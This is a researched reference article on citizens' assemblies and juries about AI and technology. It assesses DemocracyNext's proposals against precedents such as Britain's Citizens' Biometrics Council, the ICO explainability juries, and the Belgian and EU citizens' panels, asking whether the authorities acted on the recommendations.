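# Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI and technology: the precedents for DemocracyNext's proposals

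## What does DemocracyNext propose for AI, and what counts as a precedent?

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually 40 to 150, chosen by lottery to reflect a wider population. They spend several days learning about a public issue, discussing it and making recommendations to the body that asked for them. Researchers use the term "mini-public" for assemblies and for the juries, panels and councils that work the same way. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney et al., 2026) counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. Their subjects range from abortion and same-sex marriage to urban planning and climate change, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. A small share have dealt with technology.

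DemocracyNext is an international research institute that campaigns for citizens' assemblies. Its founder, Claudia Chwalisz, led work on citizen participation at the OECD, the policy organisation of mostly rich countries, from 2018 to 2022, and helped to design the first permanent assemblies, in Paris, Brussels and the German-speaking part of Belgium. The institute now wants governments to use them for questions about AI. Several public bodies and charities have already run similar exercises on face recognition, health data or AI itself, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether the idea works.

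### How an assembly works

An assembly's commissioning body, which may be a government, regulator, university or charity, sets the question, pays for the process and receives the results. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* (2020), which draw on close to 300 cases, recommend a neutral question in plain language about a defined public problem. A separate organisation should run the process at arm's length, so that the commissioning body cannot steer it from day to day.

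DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* describes a two-stage lottery, known as sortition. The organisers first send invitations to a large number of people picked at random, often 10,000 to 30,000. A second draw, among those who volunteer, fills the seats so that the group matches the population on gender, age, place and a marker of social position such as education. This corrects for demographics better than for enthusiasm, because the second draw includes only people who volunteered. DemocracyNext acknowledges that poorer, younger and rural people respond less often. Paying members and covering childcare helps a little with this.

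To help members learn about the issue, a group of specialists with differing views prepares briefing material and a list of speakers. Under the OECD principles, members can also question advocates of their own choosing. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes how trained facilitators guide members through the evidence and towards common ground, alternating between small tables and the full room. The members then draft recommendations and vote on them. This process should take at least four full days, usually spread over some months, after about two months to design it and two more to run the lottery. Costs range from about $26,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

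The authority decides what happens next. DemocracyNext advises it to publish a formal response saying which recommendations it will carry out, which it will not, and why. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* sets out a timetable for public progress reports, with the first after three months and another every six months after that.

A citizens' jury applies the same method to fewer people, usually 12 to 30, and often to a narrower question. It is cheaper and quicker but less representative. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would fill one seat on a jury of 20, and that one person would have to represent the whole group. DemocracyNext treats the names "jury" and "assembly" as more or less interchangeable, varying with size and country, so a jury can serve as a precedent for an assembly if the reader allows for its smaller size.

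### What DemocracyNext wants for AI

*The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) is the fullest statement of the institute's position. Chwalisz wrote the short paper with Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher at New York University, in the run-up to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It makes four proposals.

The first proposal is for local and regional AI assemblies, where citizens work with local government and technical experts on questions such as the rules for AI in healthcare or the use of chatbots by students and teachers. The paper uses "local" loosely, since these assemblies could also shape the policy of a national government or a university, and its one example is a national panel, which it says "was attempted in Belgium". The second proposal is for citizens' assemblies on EU policy, either a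 set of national assemblies that share a question or a single EU-wide assembly on a new issue. Verhulst and Chwalisz also want training in AI literacy, ethics and governance for local officials and groups, and local models of data governance that respect local law and custom while staying compatible with global standards. Past mini-publics provide a good deal of evidence about the two kinds of assembly, but very little about the training or the data models.

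The proposals rest on a view that the paper calls AI localism, which holds that AI is often best governed close to where people use it. Verhulst and Chwalisz give four reasons. First, AI in a hospital or a school raises questions of value that people in different places answer differently, so local people know things that a global forum would miss. Second, proximity builds trust, since residents can watch a decision being made and influence it. Third, proximity can earn a "social licence", the informal consent of a community, which legal compliance alone does not bring. Fourth, a citizens' assembly makes decisions more legitimate and better informed, because its members have time to weigh the trade-offs.

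These expectations are reasonable, but the paper offers no measurements to support them. Its main empirical support is a database of 153 examples of AI localism. Some of these, such as city rules for assessing the impact of algorithms, show that cities govern AI but not whether randomly selected residents took part.

Localism is also an odd word for the EU proposal, given that the EU has some 450 million inhabitants. But the EU, like a city council, can make binding rules, and that seems to matter more to the argument than distance does.

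### The dispute over a global assembly

In the paper, Verhulst and Chwalisz oppose the rival idea of a single citizens' assembly on AI for the whole world, mainly because no public authority at that level has "teeth or enforcement mechanisms", so nobody who receives the recommendations can carry them out. They add that global assemblies produce vague statements, citing the global assembly on climate, which they date to 2022. Its declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance", and they find it hard to point to any concrete effect.

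One case is weak evidence for a general rule about vagueness. A national assembly given an equally broad question might well write something equally vague. The lack of an authority is much harder to overcome.

*Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for a public say over data, draws on interviews and workshops to set out five options. One is an independent global assembly. Citizens could instead review the work of AI summits and international scientific reports. Organisers could also run linked dialogues across many countries, use technology to collect views on a large scale, or add AI to the agenda of deliberations that are happening anyway. Davies justifies global deliberation by arguing that some questions, such as which shared values should guide AI development, are too large for the industry or any single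 government to settle. Linking citizens' deliberations to a summit would at least put their conclusions in front of ministers. But a summit cannot enforce anything either, so this meets only part of the objection.

The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued for a global assembly for longer. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, proposed that the UN commission one. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) lays out a plan in three tiers: a fast worldwide consultation through chatbots, then live online deliberation, then local and national assemblies that feed a concluding global one. Landemore accepts that the result would not be legally binding. The model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that flout it damage their reputations.

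A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026) made a different argument in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The heads of leading AI companies say they would like to slow down but do not trust their rivals to do the same. The paper compares this to a "stag hunt", in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 2, a hunter should stay as long as the chance that everyone else stays is better than one half. All the hunters prefer the stag, but they settle for a hare when they lose confidence in the others. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the rest do, so players in a stag hunt need reassurance more than coercion.

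Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators inside the companies could supply the verification. But evaluators whom a company has engaged, and who judge it against its own risk thresholds, will not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents humanity and answers to no company or state. They see this independence, which Verhulst and Chwalisz consider the defect of a global assembly, as what qualifies it for the job.

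A credible witness might help two governments trust each other about the pace of AI development, but would be of no use to a health authority deciding whether software may read its patients' scans. It is also unclear why the US or Chinese government should believe laypeople who would themselves depend on evaluators for the facts. Landemore's position on national and local assemblies is close to Chwalisz's: they need official standing, public money and a commitment to act, which only public authorities can provide.

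The two camps also have personal and institutional ties. Tang sits on DemocracyNext's advisory council. The Data Tank, which Verhulst co-founded, supports Citizens' Track on AI, a 2026 campaign for citizen deliberation in both international AI governance and local decisions. Verhulst and Chwalisz describe localism as a route to better global governance and want several layers of governance. The two camps disagree mostly about what to fund next.

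### Why exercises by AI companies are weaker precedents

AI companies have also consulted the public, sometimes with far more participants than a citizens' assembly has. In 2022, Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions of harassment in virtual reality. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to try out ways of collecting public views. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow and trained a model on the answers. Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme, regards these exercises as proof that large-scale consultation is feasible.

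In a late 2025 address in Brussels, summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz made three criticisms of the companies' public consultations. The companies set the agenda and often exclude key questions. The results are only advisory. The process also falls short of the usual standards, with online-only formats, narrow samples, unclear effects and, in some cases, a filter that removes people who know nothing about AI.

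No rule obliged Anthropic to repeat its 2023 public exercise when it wrote a new constitution for its models, published in January 2026. By Landemore's account, a small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and the model itself, without a similar exercise.

Most government assemblies are also advisory, and governments also choose the questions, so ruling out company consultations on those two grounds would rule out almost every other case too. Company consultations differ because the company is designing the oversight of its own products. A legislature or regulator that consults the public about AI is deciding how to use its powers over others, and voters, courts and the press can ask what it did with the answer. A charity has no such powers, but it usually has no product to protect and can ask awkward questions. Public and civil-society cases are therefore the closer precedents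 for what DemocracyNext proposes, although a charity must persuade another body to act.

### What real influence looks like: Paris

Chwalisz's example of a mini-public with influence is unrelated to AI. Paris set up a permanent citizens' assembly in 2021 and wrote its role into the rules of the city council. Between September 2023 and April 2024, some of its members worked on a "citizen bill", a proposal that the council would debate and vote on. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* reports that the mayor and the city executive suggested three possible subjects. The resulting bill dealt with homelessness.

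Normally an assembly hands over its recommendations and officials take months to reply. Chwalisz's *From Recommendations to Implementation* describes a different process in Paris, where members met with politicians and civil servants for three drafting sessions. They went through the members' 43 ideas one at a time, asking whether each was feasible, how long it would take, what the city was already doing and what they could combine. They produced 20 measures and a text they had written together "to the comma". The members approved it unanimously, and the council adopted it in July 2024, with a promise to review progress after a year. Opposition parties had been welcome at every plenary session.

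In 2025 the council adopted another set of 20 measures from the assembly, this time on democracy in the city, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*.

The essay's evidence on the Paris assembly has limits. Chwalisz helped design the assembly, and the essay relies heavily on an interview with its secretary general, Elian Belon, who credits strong support from the mayor. The essay also does not break down how many of the 43 ideas the drafters merged and how many they dropped. This is a significant gap because officials can remove an unwelcome idea more quietly during drafting than they could reject it in a published reply. Still, joint drafting makes it unusually easy to trace citizens' influence from what they asked for to what a council enacted.

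### Tests for the cases

Four tests follow from this. The first three come from the OECD principles and DemocracyNext's guidance, which overlap heavily because many of the same people wrote them.

Members should be chosen by lottery, with a check that the final group resembles the population. They should have enough time, with four full days as the benchmark, and hear balanced evidence from people who disagree with each other. The commissioning body should be able to act on the recommendations. If a charity commissioned the process, this test applies instead to the government or regulator that the recommendations were aimed at.

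The last test is follow-up, meaning what the authorities did with the recommendations. The four-step scale for it is this reference's own:

1. **Received.** The authority took delivery of the recommendations.
2. **Answered in public.** It published a reply that addressed them.
3. **Matched by a later decision.** A law, rule or budget agreed with what the members had asked for.
4. **Shown to have changed that decision.** Documents, drafts or testimony indicate that the authority would have decided differently without them.

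Most mistakes happen between the third step and the fourth. A government that already intends to restrict face recognition can commission an assembly, receive a recommendation to restrict it, and announce that it has listened. Critics call this citizenwashing, which means using a mini-public to make a policy look democratic when the authority had already chosen it. Even an honest match may be a coincidence, since members and ministers follow the same news. The Paris bill reaches the fourth step in its wording, because assembly members helped write the text the council voted on. To tell whether they influenced any single measure in it, one would still need to know what the city was planning before citizens were involved.

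## Did Britain act on its citizens' juries on biometrics and AI?

Britain has partly acted on its citizens' juries. The best-documented case is the Citizens' Biometrics Council, 50 people who met during 2020 to work out which uses of face recognition, fingerprinting and similar technologies are acceptable. Britain's data protection regulator went back to the council's members while preparing guidance for organisations, and says they helped. In November 2026 the government promised a law on police face recognition that would meet several of the council's requests, but the evidence suggests it did so for other reasons.

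### How the Council worked

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent institute that researches data and AI, designed and commissioned the Council. It had already taken a side in 2019, when it called for a moratorium on facial recognition. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes the safeguards. An outside firm, Hopkins Van Mil, facilitated the sessions. An oversight group, with people from the Metropolitan Police, the data protection regulator and the digital identity company Yoti, advised on topics and balance. Council members questioned police strategists, technology vendors and a campaigner from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group.

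A market research agency recruited the members around Bristol and Manchester instead of drawing them by lottery. It used criteria including age, ethnicity, disability, social background and attitudes to the use of data. The Institute deliberately over-represented groups that biometrics might harm most. The members were probably more varied than those a small lottery would have chosen, but only people the agency could reach and who were willing to do paid research had a chance of a seat.

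The Institute planned three weekends for each of two groups of 30. The pandemic interrupted them in March 2020, when the Bristol group had finished two weekends and the Manchester group one. The workshops resumed online in September, in sessions of up to two hours, and ended in October with 50 members. Peppin gives the total as 60 hours. The original timetable came to only 36 hours a person, so Peppin probably added the two groups together, at about 30 hours each. Even at 30 hours, the Council would meet the benchmark of four full days.

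The Institute also set up three Community Voices groups, for people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, each with seven to twelve members. They met for about two hours before the main workshops to suggest what the Council should discuss, and again afterwards to comment on its findings. At least one person from each group also took part in the Council's workshops. Even so, members of the LGBTQI+ group observed that the Council spent more time on racial injustice than on prejudice against gay and transgender people, perhaps because the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news.

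### What the members asked for

The members drafted their recommendations in small groups, and the Institute published all of them without seeking agreement from the full Council. The Institute later counted 30, though the published list has 31 entries and repeats some sentences. Some recommendations conflict. One would require 99% accuracy in police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while another would require 100%. The members had mixed views on crime prevention. Cameras outside a railway station seemed acceptable, but body-worn cameras did not, because of their effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities.

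Peppin groups the recommendations under new law, independent oversight and minimum standards. Some members wanted a "Biometrics Act" with annual reviews and prison as a possible penalty. They thought too many bodies shared oversight and wanted a single one with "some teeth" and the power to license uses of biometrics. A technology would have to meet standards for accuracy, bias, security and consent before anyone deployed it. One recommendation would put a biometrics officer in every company that uses the technology. Members also recommended that nobody roll out biometrics on a large scale until the laws were in place.

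It is hard to say how much of this began with the members. The data protection regulator and two government-appointed commissioners had already argued that the law was out of date, and the Council heard from all of them. One member said "everyone, without fail" had told them the problem needed sorting out. So a later law on biometrics could owe as much to the witnesses as to the Council. The more unusual requests, such as the biometrics officer and the 99% threshold, are better evidence of the Council's influence, because a government is less likely to get them from elsewhere.

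### The regulator's guidance

The Institute has no regulatory power, so the recommendations needed an authority willing to use them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, came forward in 2022. It was preparing guidance on biometrics and wanted to test its plans on people who already knew the subject. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), 32 of the original 50 participants agreed to return, all within 48 hours of the invitation. Thirty took part in three online workshops in November 2022, which totalled a little over five hours.

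On the whole, the jurors thought the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their recommendations, and many felt reassured that its plans covered bias, consent and transparency. Their doubts were mostly about enforcement. Some called the ICO toothless. They pointed out that a fine of several million pounds may be just a cost of doing business for a company worth billions, and they did not see how the ICO could inspect all the organisations that now use biometrics. They also disliked a system that seemed to act only after harm was done, and suggested a public register of uses, or licences that organisations would need before using biometrics. When the organisers asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 chose rules.

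The ICO published its *Biometric data guidance* in draft in August 2023 and in final form in February 2024. Under the guidance, an organisation that uses biometrics to recognise people will often need their explicit consent, and if it relies on consent it must offer a suitable alternative to anyone who refuses. It must make sure that its system does not discriminate, and it should monitor how often the system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one. These points fit what the Council's members had said about consent and fairness. One of the guidance's examples is a gym chain that wants to replace swipe cards with face recognition, and the Council had discussed a gym that did the same.

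The similarity may be a coincidence, because the ICO was dealing with a similar real case. Slaughter and May's *Who's who* (2024) notes that it had just ordered Serco Leisure, a leisure centre operator, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to monitor employees' attendance. The order also addresses part of the members' complaint about weak enforcement, since it ended a use of biometrics instead of imposing a fine for it.

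The guidance explains existing law and creates no new duties. It does not cover the police or the security services. It also leaves out systems that infer things about people, such as their emotions, which the ICO planned to cover separately. The members had asked for rules, but the ICO held that only Parliament could change them.

The ICO has said that the discussions "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". Authorities seldom say even that much, and the statement makes this a borderline case of the fourth step of follow-up, where citizens demonstrably changed a decision. But it is vague about whether the members altered the text. The ICO's summary of the later public consultation lists the changes made between the draft and the final version, such as a new section on people's rights over their data. The summary links these changes to 49 responses, 31 of them from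 employers, biometrics suppliers and trade or professional bodies, and does not mention the Council.

The ICO's impact assessment, *Biometric Recognition Guidance* (2024), traces the need for guidance to an earlier call for views that had revealed confusion about the law, so the idea of writing it did not come from the members. They most likely influenced what the draft emphasised, but the ICO has not tied any particular passage to them in either its acknowledgement or its summary.

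### The facial recognition reforms

Police use was a matter for the government, which for several years seemed to be moving towards less oversight. In September 2023 the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2023), who oversaw police biometrics and public cameras, warned that a data protection bill then in Parliament would leave too little oversight. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election. In December 2025 the new government opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use.

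The Home Office, the interior ministry, gave its reasons in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Police already had a legal basis for face recognition, but the rules were scattered. A resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and a set of local documents to understand how the cameras on the high street were used. The Home Office concluded that these scattered rules did not give the police enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale" or consistently reassure the public. It wanted a law partly so that a large rollout could go ahead, while some Council members had wanted a law in place before any such rollout.

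The government responded on 4 November 2026 in two Home Office documents, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) and an accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The table compares them with the 2021 recommendations.

| What Council members asked for | What the Home Office promised or did | How close |
|---|---|---|
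| A law that sets limits on biometrics in every sector | A statutory framework for law enforcement and other public bodies | Close, for public bodies |
| One independent body with teeth and a licensing power | A watchdog that takes over existing roles and can seek a court injunction against a police force | Close, but the announcement mentions no licences |
| Accurate, unbiased systems, with 99% accuracy for police | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Partial, with no accuracy threshold announced |
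| Opt-in consent, limits on data sharing and a biometrics officer in companies | A separate legal code for businesses that use face recognition against crime | Weak |
| Members of the public among those who set the rules | No such role in the announcement | None |
| No large-scale rollout before legislation | £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans | Opposite |

The Home Office changed its position on private companies during the consultation. In 2025 it proposed to leave shops and nightclubs under existing data protection law. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, a Birmingham Law School blog post, Page criticised this and argued for consistent standards for police and private users. Eleven months later the Home Office added the code for businesses. This brought the reform closer to what the Council had wanted, though criticism in the consultation is the more obvious reason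 for the change. The code appears to leave out companies that use biometrics for convenience, like the gym, even though members most wanted opt-in consent for those uses.

None of this is law yet. On 17 November 2026 William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to lay the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards the bill would contain and which it would leave to a code of practice. He also asked how the rules would be enforced on businesses and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The members had asked the ICO much the same questions about enforcement and resources four years earlier.

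### Why the government acted

The Home Office did not mention the Council among the reports it welcomed in 2025, or in the list of evidence it considered in the introduction to its 2026 response. It relied on newer research of its own, including a survey of 3,920 adults. Two in three supported police use of face recognition, and only 8% called live face recognition for crime "never acceptable". The Home Office also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* records that it had also helped to pay for a separate dialogue with 58 people on police use of AI. The Council's findings were more than five years old by 2026, which may be enough to explain the omission.

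Other pressures explain the reform at least as well. In August 2020, while the Council was suspended, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges had brought the case with the civil rights group Liberty, and the judges found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework. Unlike citizens' recommendations, a ruling like that shows police forces that they may lose in court.

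Regulators kept pressing for reform. Webster described the existing rules as overly complex in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, and the ICO asked for more specific legislation, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also wanted a law, objecting in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police and companies had spread facial recognition without specific legislation. The legal reform charity JUSTICE (2026) called for a framework that covered more than the police.

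The Ryder Review is harder to separate from the Council, because the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned it to run in parallel with the Council. Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, concluded in 2022 that the law on biometrics was not fit for purpose, and the Home Office welcomed his review, among other reports. *Countermeasures* (Chang, 2022) then drew on the review, the Council and a survey to make the Institute's case for new primary legislation, a new regulatory function and coverage of private companies. The Home Office also welcomed a 2025 report from the Institute.

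The members' views could plausibly have reached ministers indirectly, through a long campaign by the Institute that commissioned their work. But I would expect clearer evidence if those views had shaped the details of policy.

The government's announcement includes neither the 99% threshold nor the biometrics officer. If Parliament passes the bill, the law will match several of the Council's recommendations, which is the third step of follow-up. There is no evidence yet that the government would have decided differently without those recommendations.

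### Juries on explaining AI decisions

The ICO was more directly involved in two earlier citizens' juries, which it helped to commission. In 2018 the government asked it to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, on guidance about explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each had 18 members and spent five days on the subject in early 2019.

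The jurors considered three imaginary AI systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. Jurors voted on which they would prefer for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

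Van der Veer and colleagues analysed the jurors' votes in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical cases, but valued explanation at least as much in the other two. They reasoned that an explanation can help a rejected applicant do better next time and help people spot bias in the system.

The choice was somewhat artificial, since an explainable system is not always the less accurate one. But it gave the ICO a useful finding, that the explanation people want depends on the setting. The ICO reported this as a main theme of its research in 2019, and in its guidance with the Turing Institute, published in May 2020, it asks organisations to consider context when they decide what to explain. The ICO had also consulted industry, and it did not treat the juries' votes on medical cases as a reason to excuse hospitals from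 explaining. Still, the juries' influence is easier to believe here than with the Home Office, because the ICO itself put the question to the jurors before writing its guidance.

### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data ran its People's Panel on AI without a government commission or any government commitment to respond. The panel brought together 11 randomly selected people, slightly fewer than a normal citizens' jury, around the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The summit was open only to invited governments, companies and experts, so the panel followed the AI Fringe, a parallel programme of public events. The panel's members called for a global body to govern AI and for a British system that would give citizens a central role in decisions.

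## What did the Belgian and EU citizens' panels produce, and who followed up?

In early 2024, three months after Britain's People's Panel on AI, Belgium's foreign ministry asked 60 randomly selected people how AI should develop in Europe. Unlike the British panel, this one had government backing, and it produced nine broad messages. A year earlier, the European Commission had gathered 23 recommendations on virtual worlds from a panel of 150 people. Politicians praised the Belgian messages, and the Commission used some of its panel's recommendations in a policy paper, but there is little evidence that either panel changed a decision. Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that both panels served to build support for policies the EU had already chosen.

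### How the Belgian panel worked

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate EU law, for the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry used the presidency to commission the panel and hired three firms to run it, including Missions Publiques, a consultancy that specialises in citizen participation. The members met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April, well over the benchmark of four full days.

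The panel's final report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024, explains how the organisers filled the seats. They posted 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 positive replies, about 7%. Half the letters went to people in less favourable social and economic positions, who volunteer less often. Even so, people educated beyond secondary school took 47% of the seats, against a target of 41%. The organisers deliberately over-represented young people, and 23 of the 60 members were under 25. The addresses came from a commercial database covering three million residents, so much of the population could not be invited.

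The panel's members had to say how they saw AI developing further in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought for society, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a "vision" instead of specific recommendations, partly because technical advice on AI quickly goes out of date. They gave no formal introduction to AI at the start because they believed it would impose a framework on the discussion. Members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields from health to defence, and chose their own themes. Experts then responded to the points the members had raised.

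With such an open brief, this national panel, like the global climate assembly, produced some very general statements, such as that AI should help people without replacing them. A broad question seems to be enough to produce vague answers at any scale.

### The nine messages

The messages cover work, education, economic power, scientific research, the environment, deepfakes, the EU's position in the world, global agreements and human involvement in AI decisions. Most of the concrete ideas come further down, in lists of "avenues to explore".

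The members wanted the time that AI saves at work to go into better jobs and a better work-life balance. They worried that it would instead lead to lower pay, fewer staff or a later retirement age. They thought every profession would need continuous training, and that a "robot tax" (a levy on automation) might help pay for it.

The members considered it unsustainable for a few mostly non-European companies, such as OpenAI, to control the direction of AI. They thought those companies could endanger democracy by cutting off services or blocking information. They preferred several European companies to a single champion, which would be another monopoly. They suggested taxing the profits from using AI, and thought a universal basic income was worth exploring if people do less of the work. But they admitted that their views were not fully developed, and proposed a separate panel on the economy.

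On the environment, they proposed an EU regulation that would assess uses of AI against set criteria and penalise suppliers whose applications did not meet them. They thought the assessment should consider an application's value to society as well as its environmental impact, so that a medical system might justify more energy use than a frivolous one. They also suggested that people could see an ecological score before downloading an application. One member objected that making polluters pay would mainly punish research and development, and that it was hard to say whether the polluter was the user or the developer.

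The EU's AI Act sorts AI uses into four levels of risk, with stricter rules at higher levels. The members were surprised to learn that it treated deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) as low risk, and wanted them moved to high risk because of the harm they do to individuals and elections. They also wanted penalties for media outlets and political parties that conceal their use of AI.

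The last message concerns human contact. The members wanted people involved throughout an AI-assisted decision, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan application, so that somebody could explain the decision or intervene before the end. They were more flexible about war, where they could accept a machine's decision if people controlled the data behind it and remained responsible for the result. The Belgian foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) simplified this in its public account, which says the panel insisted that AI should never decide alone, especially when the decision is to bomb a target.

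### What happened to the messages

The panel came too late to influence the original AI Act. EU negotiators had reached a deal on 9 December 2023, a month before the first invitations went out. The ministry instead hoped to inspire Belgium's own positions on AI and the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, in which national leaders set the Union's priorities. The timetable was still tight, because the members presented their report on 25 May 2024 and the leaders adopted the agenda on 27 June, with European and Belgian elections in between.

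In their introduction, the members wrote, "Now we expect decision makers to do their share of the work." FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes the Prime Minister as saying that the results "can feed into the policies" of the EU. He also invited the members to his office to discuss their report. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, praised a vision that could "inspire all levels of governance". Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that the act already covered some of the points, while others, such as education, were new.

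DemocracyNext recommends that the authority respond to each message in turn and say which ones it will act on, but none of these reported responses does this for the nine messages. Neither the ministry's accounts nor Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* names a decision that the panel changed. The reported responses amount to the first step and part of the second on the four-step scale of follow-up.

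More investment in European AI would be weak evidence that the messages influenced later policy, because the Belgian presidency already wanted AI to make European industry more competitive. A higher risk level for deepfakes, an ecological label or a second panel on economic power would be better evidence, because on these points the members either went beyond existing policy or proposed something less expected. Politicians also faced little outside pressure to respond. The organisers invited the press to every weekend, but very few journalists came.

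### The Commission's panel on virtual worlds

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had chosen a narrower subject in 2023, virtual worlds. These are immersive digital environments, including the "metaverse" that technology companies were then promoting. After holding workshops on the technology, mainly with companies and academics, the Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends between February and April. Two were in Brussels and one was online, in a virtual world built for the panel.

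The Commission asked the members for a vision, principles and practical steps that would make virtual worlds "desirable and fair". The members voted on 23 recommendations and handed them to the Commission. More than a quarter of the recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market.

In July 2023 the Commission published its plans for virtual worlds in a communication, a policy paper with no legal force. According to Petit and Oleart, the communication acknowledged the panel but largely kept the panel's recommendations separate from the Commission's own plans, and used the recommendations only to illustrate specific points or reinforce its arguments. The Commission also held an online feedback event for the panel's members in February 2024.

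This is better follow-up than the Belgian panel received, because it left a written policy to compare with the recommendations. It reaches the second step, a public answer, and the third wherever the paper's plans agree with what the members wanted, but it does not reach the fourth. Officials could easily have written their plans first and then found recommendations to support them, and the paper would look much the same.

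### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels, took field notes and spoke to organisers, facilitators and members. They conclude that the organisers steered the discussions towards existing EU policy, which large technology companies had already shaped by lobbying. They accept that citizens may agree with a policy for good reasons, but argue that agreement means much less when the panel's design leaves little room to contest the policy.

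The Commission asked its panel how to develop virtual worlds well, which ruled out asking whether the EU should support them at all. The Belgian questions also took the further development of AI for granted, though they directly addressed its risks.

The case is stronger on the choice of experts. On the virtual worlds panel, Commission staff gave the largest share of the expert input, followed by academics and then by company representatives and consultants. Members also watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault about its industrial metaverse, without a critical view to balance it. In Belgium, most of the 40 or more experts came from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart noted that trade unions and digital rights groups were absent, and the list published by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU supports this. It includes two people from Microsoft and one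 from Agoria, a technology industry federation, but nobody identified with a union or a digital rights group. A third Microsoft employee sat on the seven-member oversight committee.

The most troubling episode concerns the last Belgian weekend. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers worried that members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the speakers to "re-balance" this negative view. Organisers should do this if members have heard only one side, but Petit and Oleart report that the experts had made no direct criticism of AI. The criticism seems to have come from the members themselves, and choosing speakers to correct members' opinions defeats the purpose of asking for them.

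The members did become more favourable to AI. In the organisers' surveys, their average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, while agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The second result is odd, given how much concern the report expresses about jobs. The organisers surveyed members only at the start and the end, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from the new speakers and how much from everything else the members heard in three weekends.

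Petit and Oleart also point out that the virtual worlds panel demanded little of companies. Only one of its 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. Another mentioned penalties for companies, but as secondary to a system of rewards. Most of the rest relied on cooperation, which suits a Commission that wants to attract investment.

### Does the Belgian report bear this out?

The criticism fits the virtual worlds panel better than the Belgian one. Petit and Oleart write that calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated the Belgian panel's economic ideas. The report does contain such calls. Members wanted to mobilise private savings, relax the law on public investment in AI and limit any new tax to profits, so as not to hold back growth.

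But the same report criticises monopolies and raises the possibility of a robot tax and a basic income. It proposes that the EU should be able to inspect the data used to train AI models, and to force companies that break its rules to withdraw their systems from the European market. It also recommends penalties for wasteful applications and stricter treatment of deepfakes than the law provides. Microsoft and Google would be unlikely to propose these measures, so if the organisers were trying to protect large technology companies, they had little success.

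Petit and Oleart also read too much into one phrase. The organisers called the panel's views "a message to society, not just political players", which they take as a strong sign that the views were never meant to serve a concrete policy aim. But the phrase means that the message was for politicians too, and according to the report's introduction, the messages are intended to guide Belgian and EU policy.

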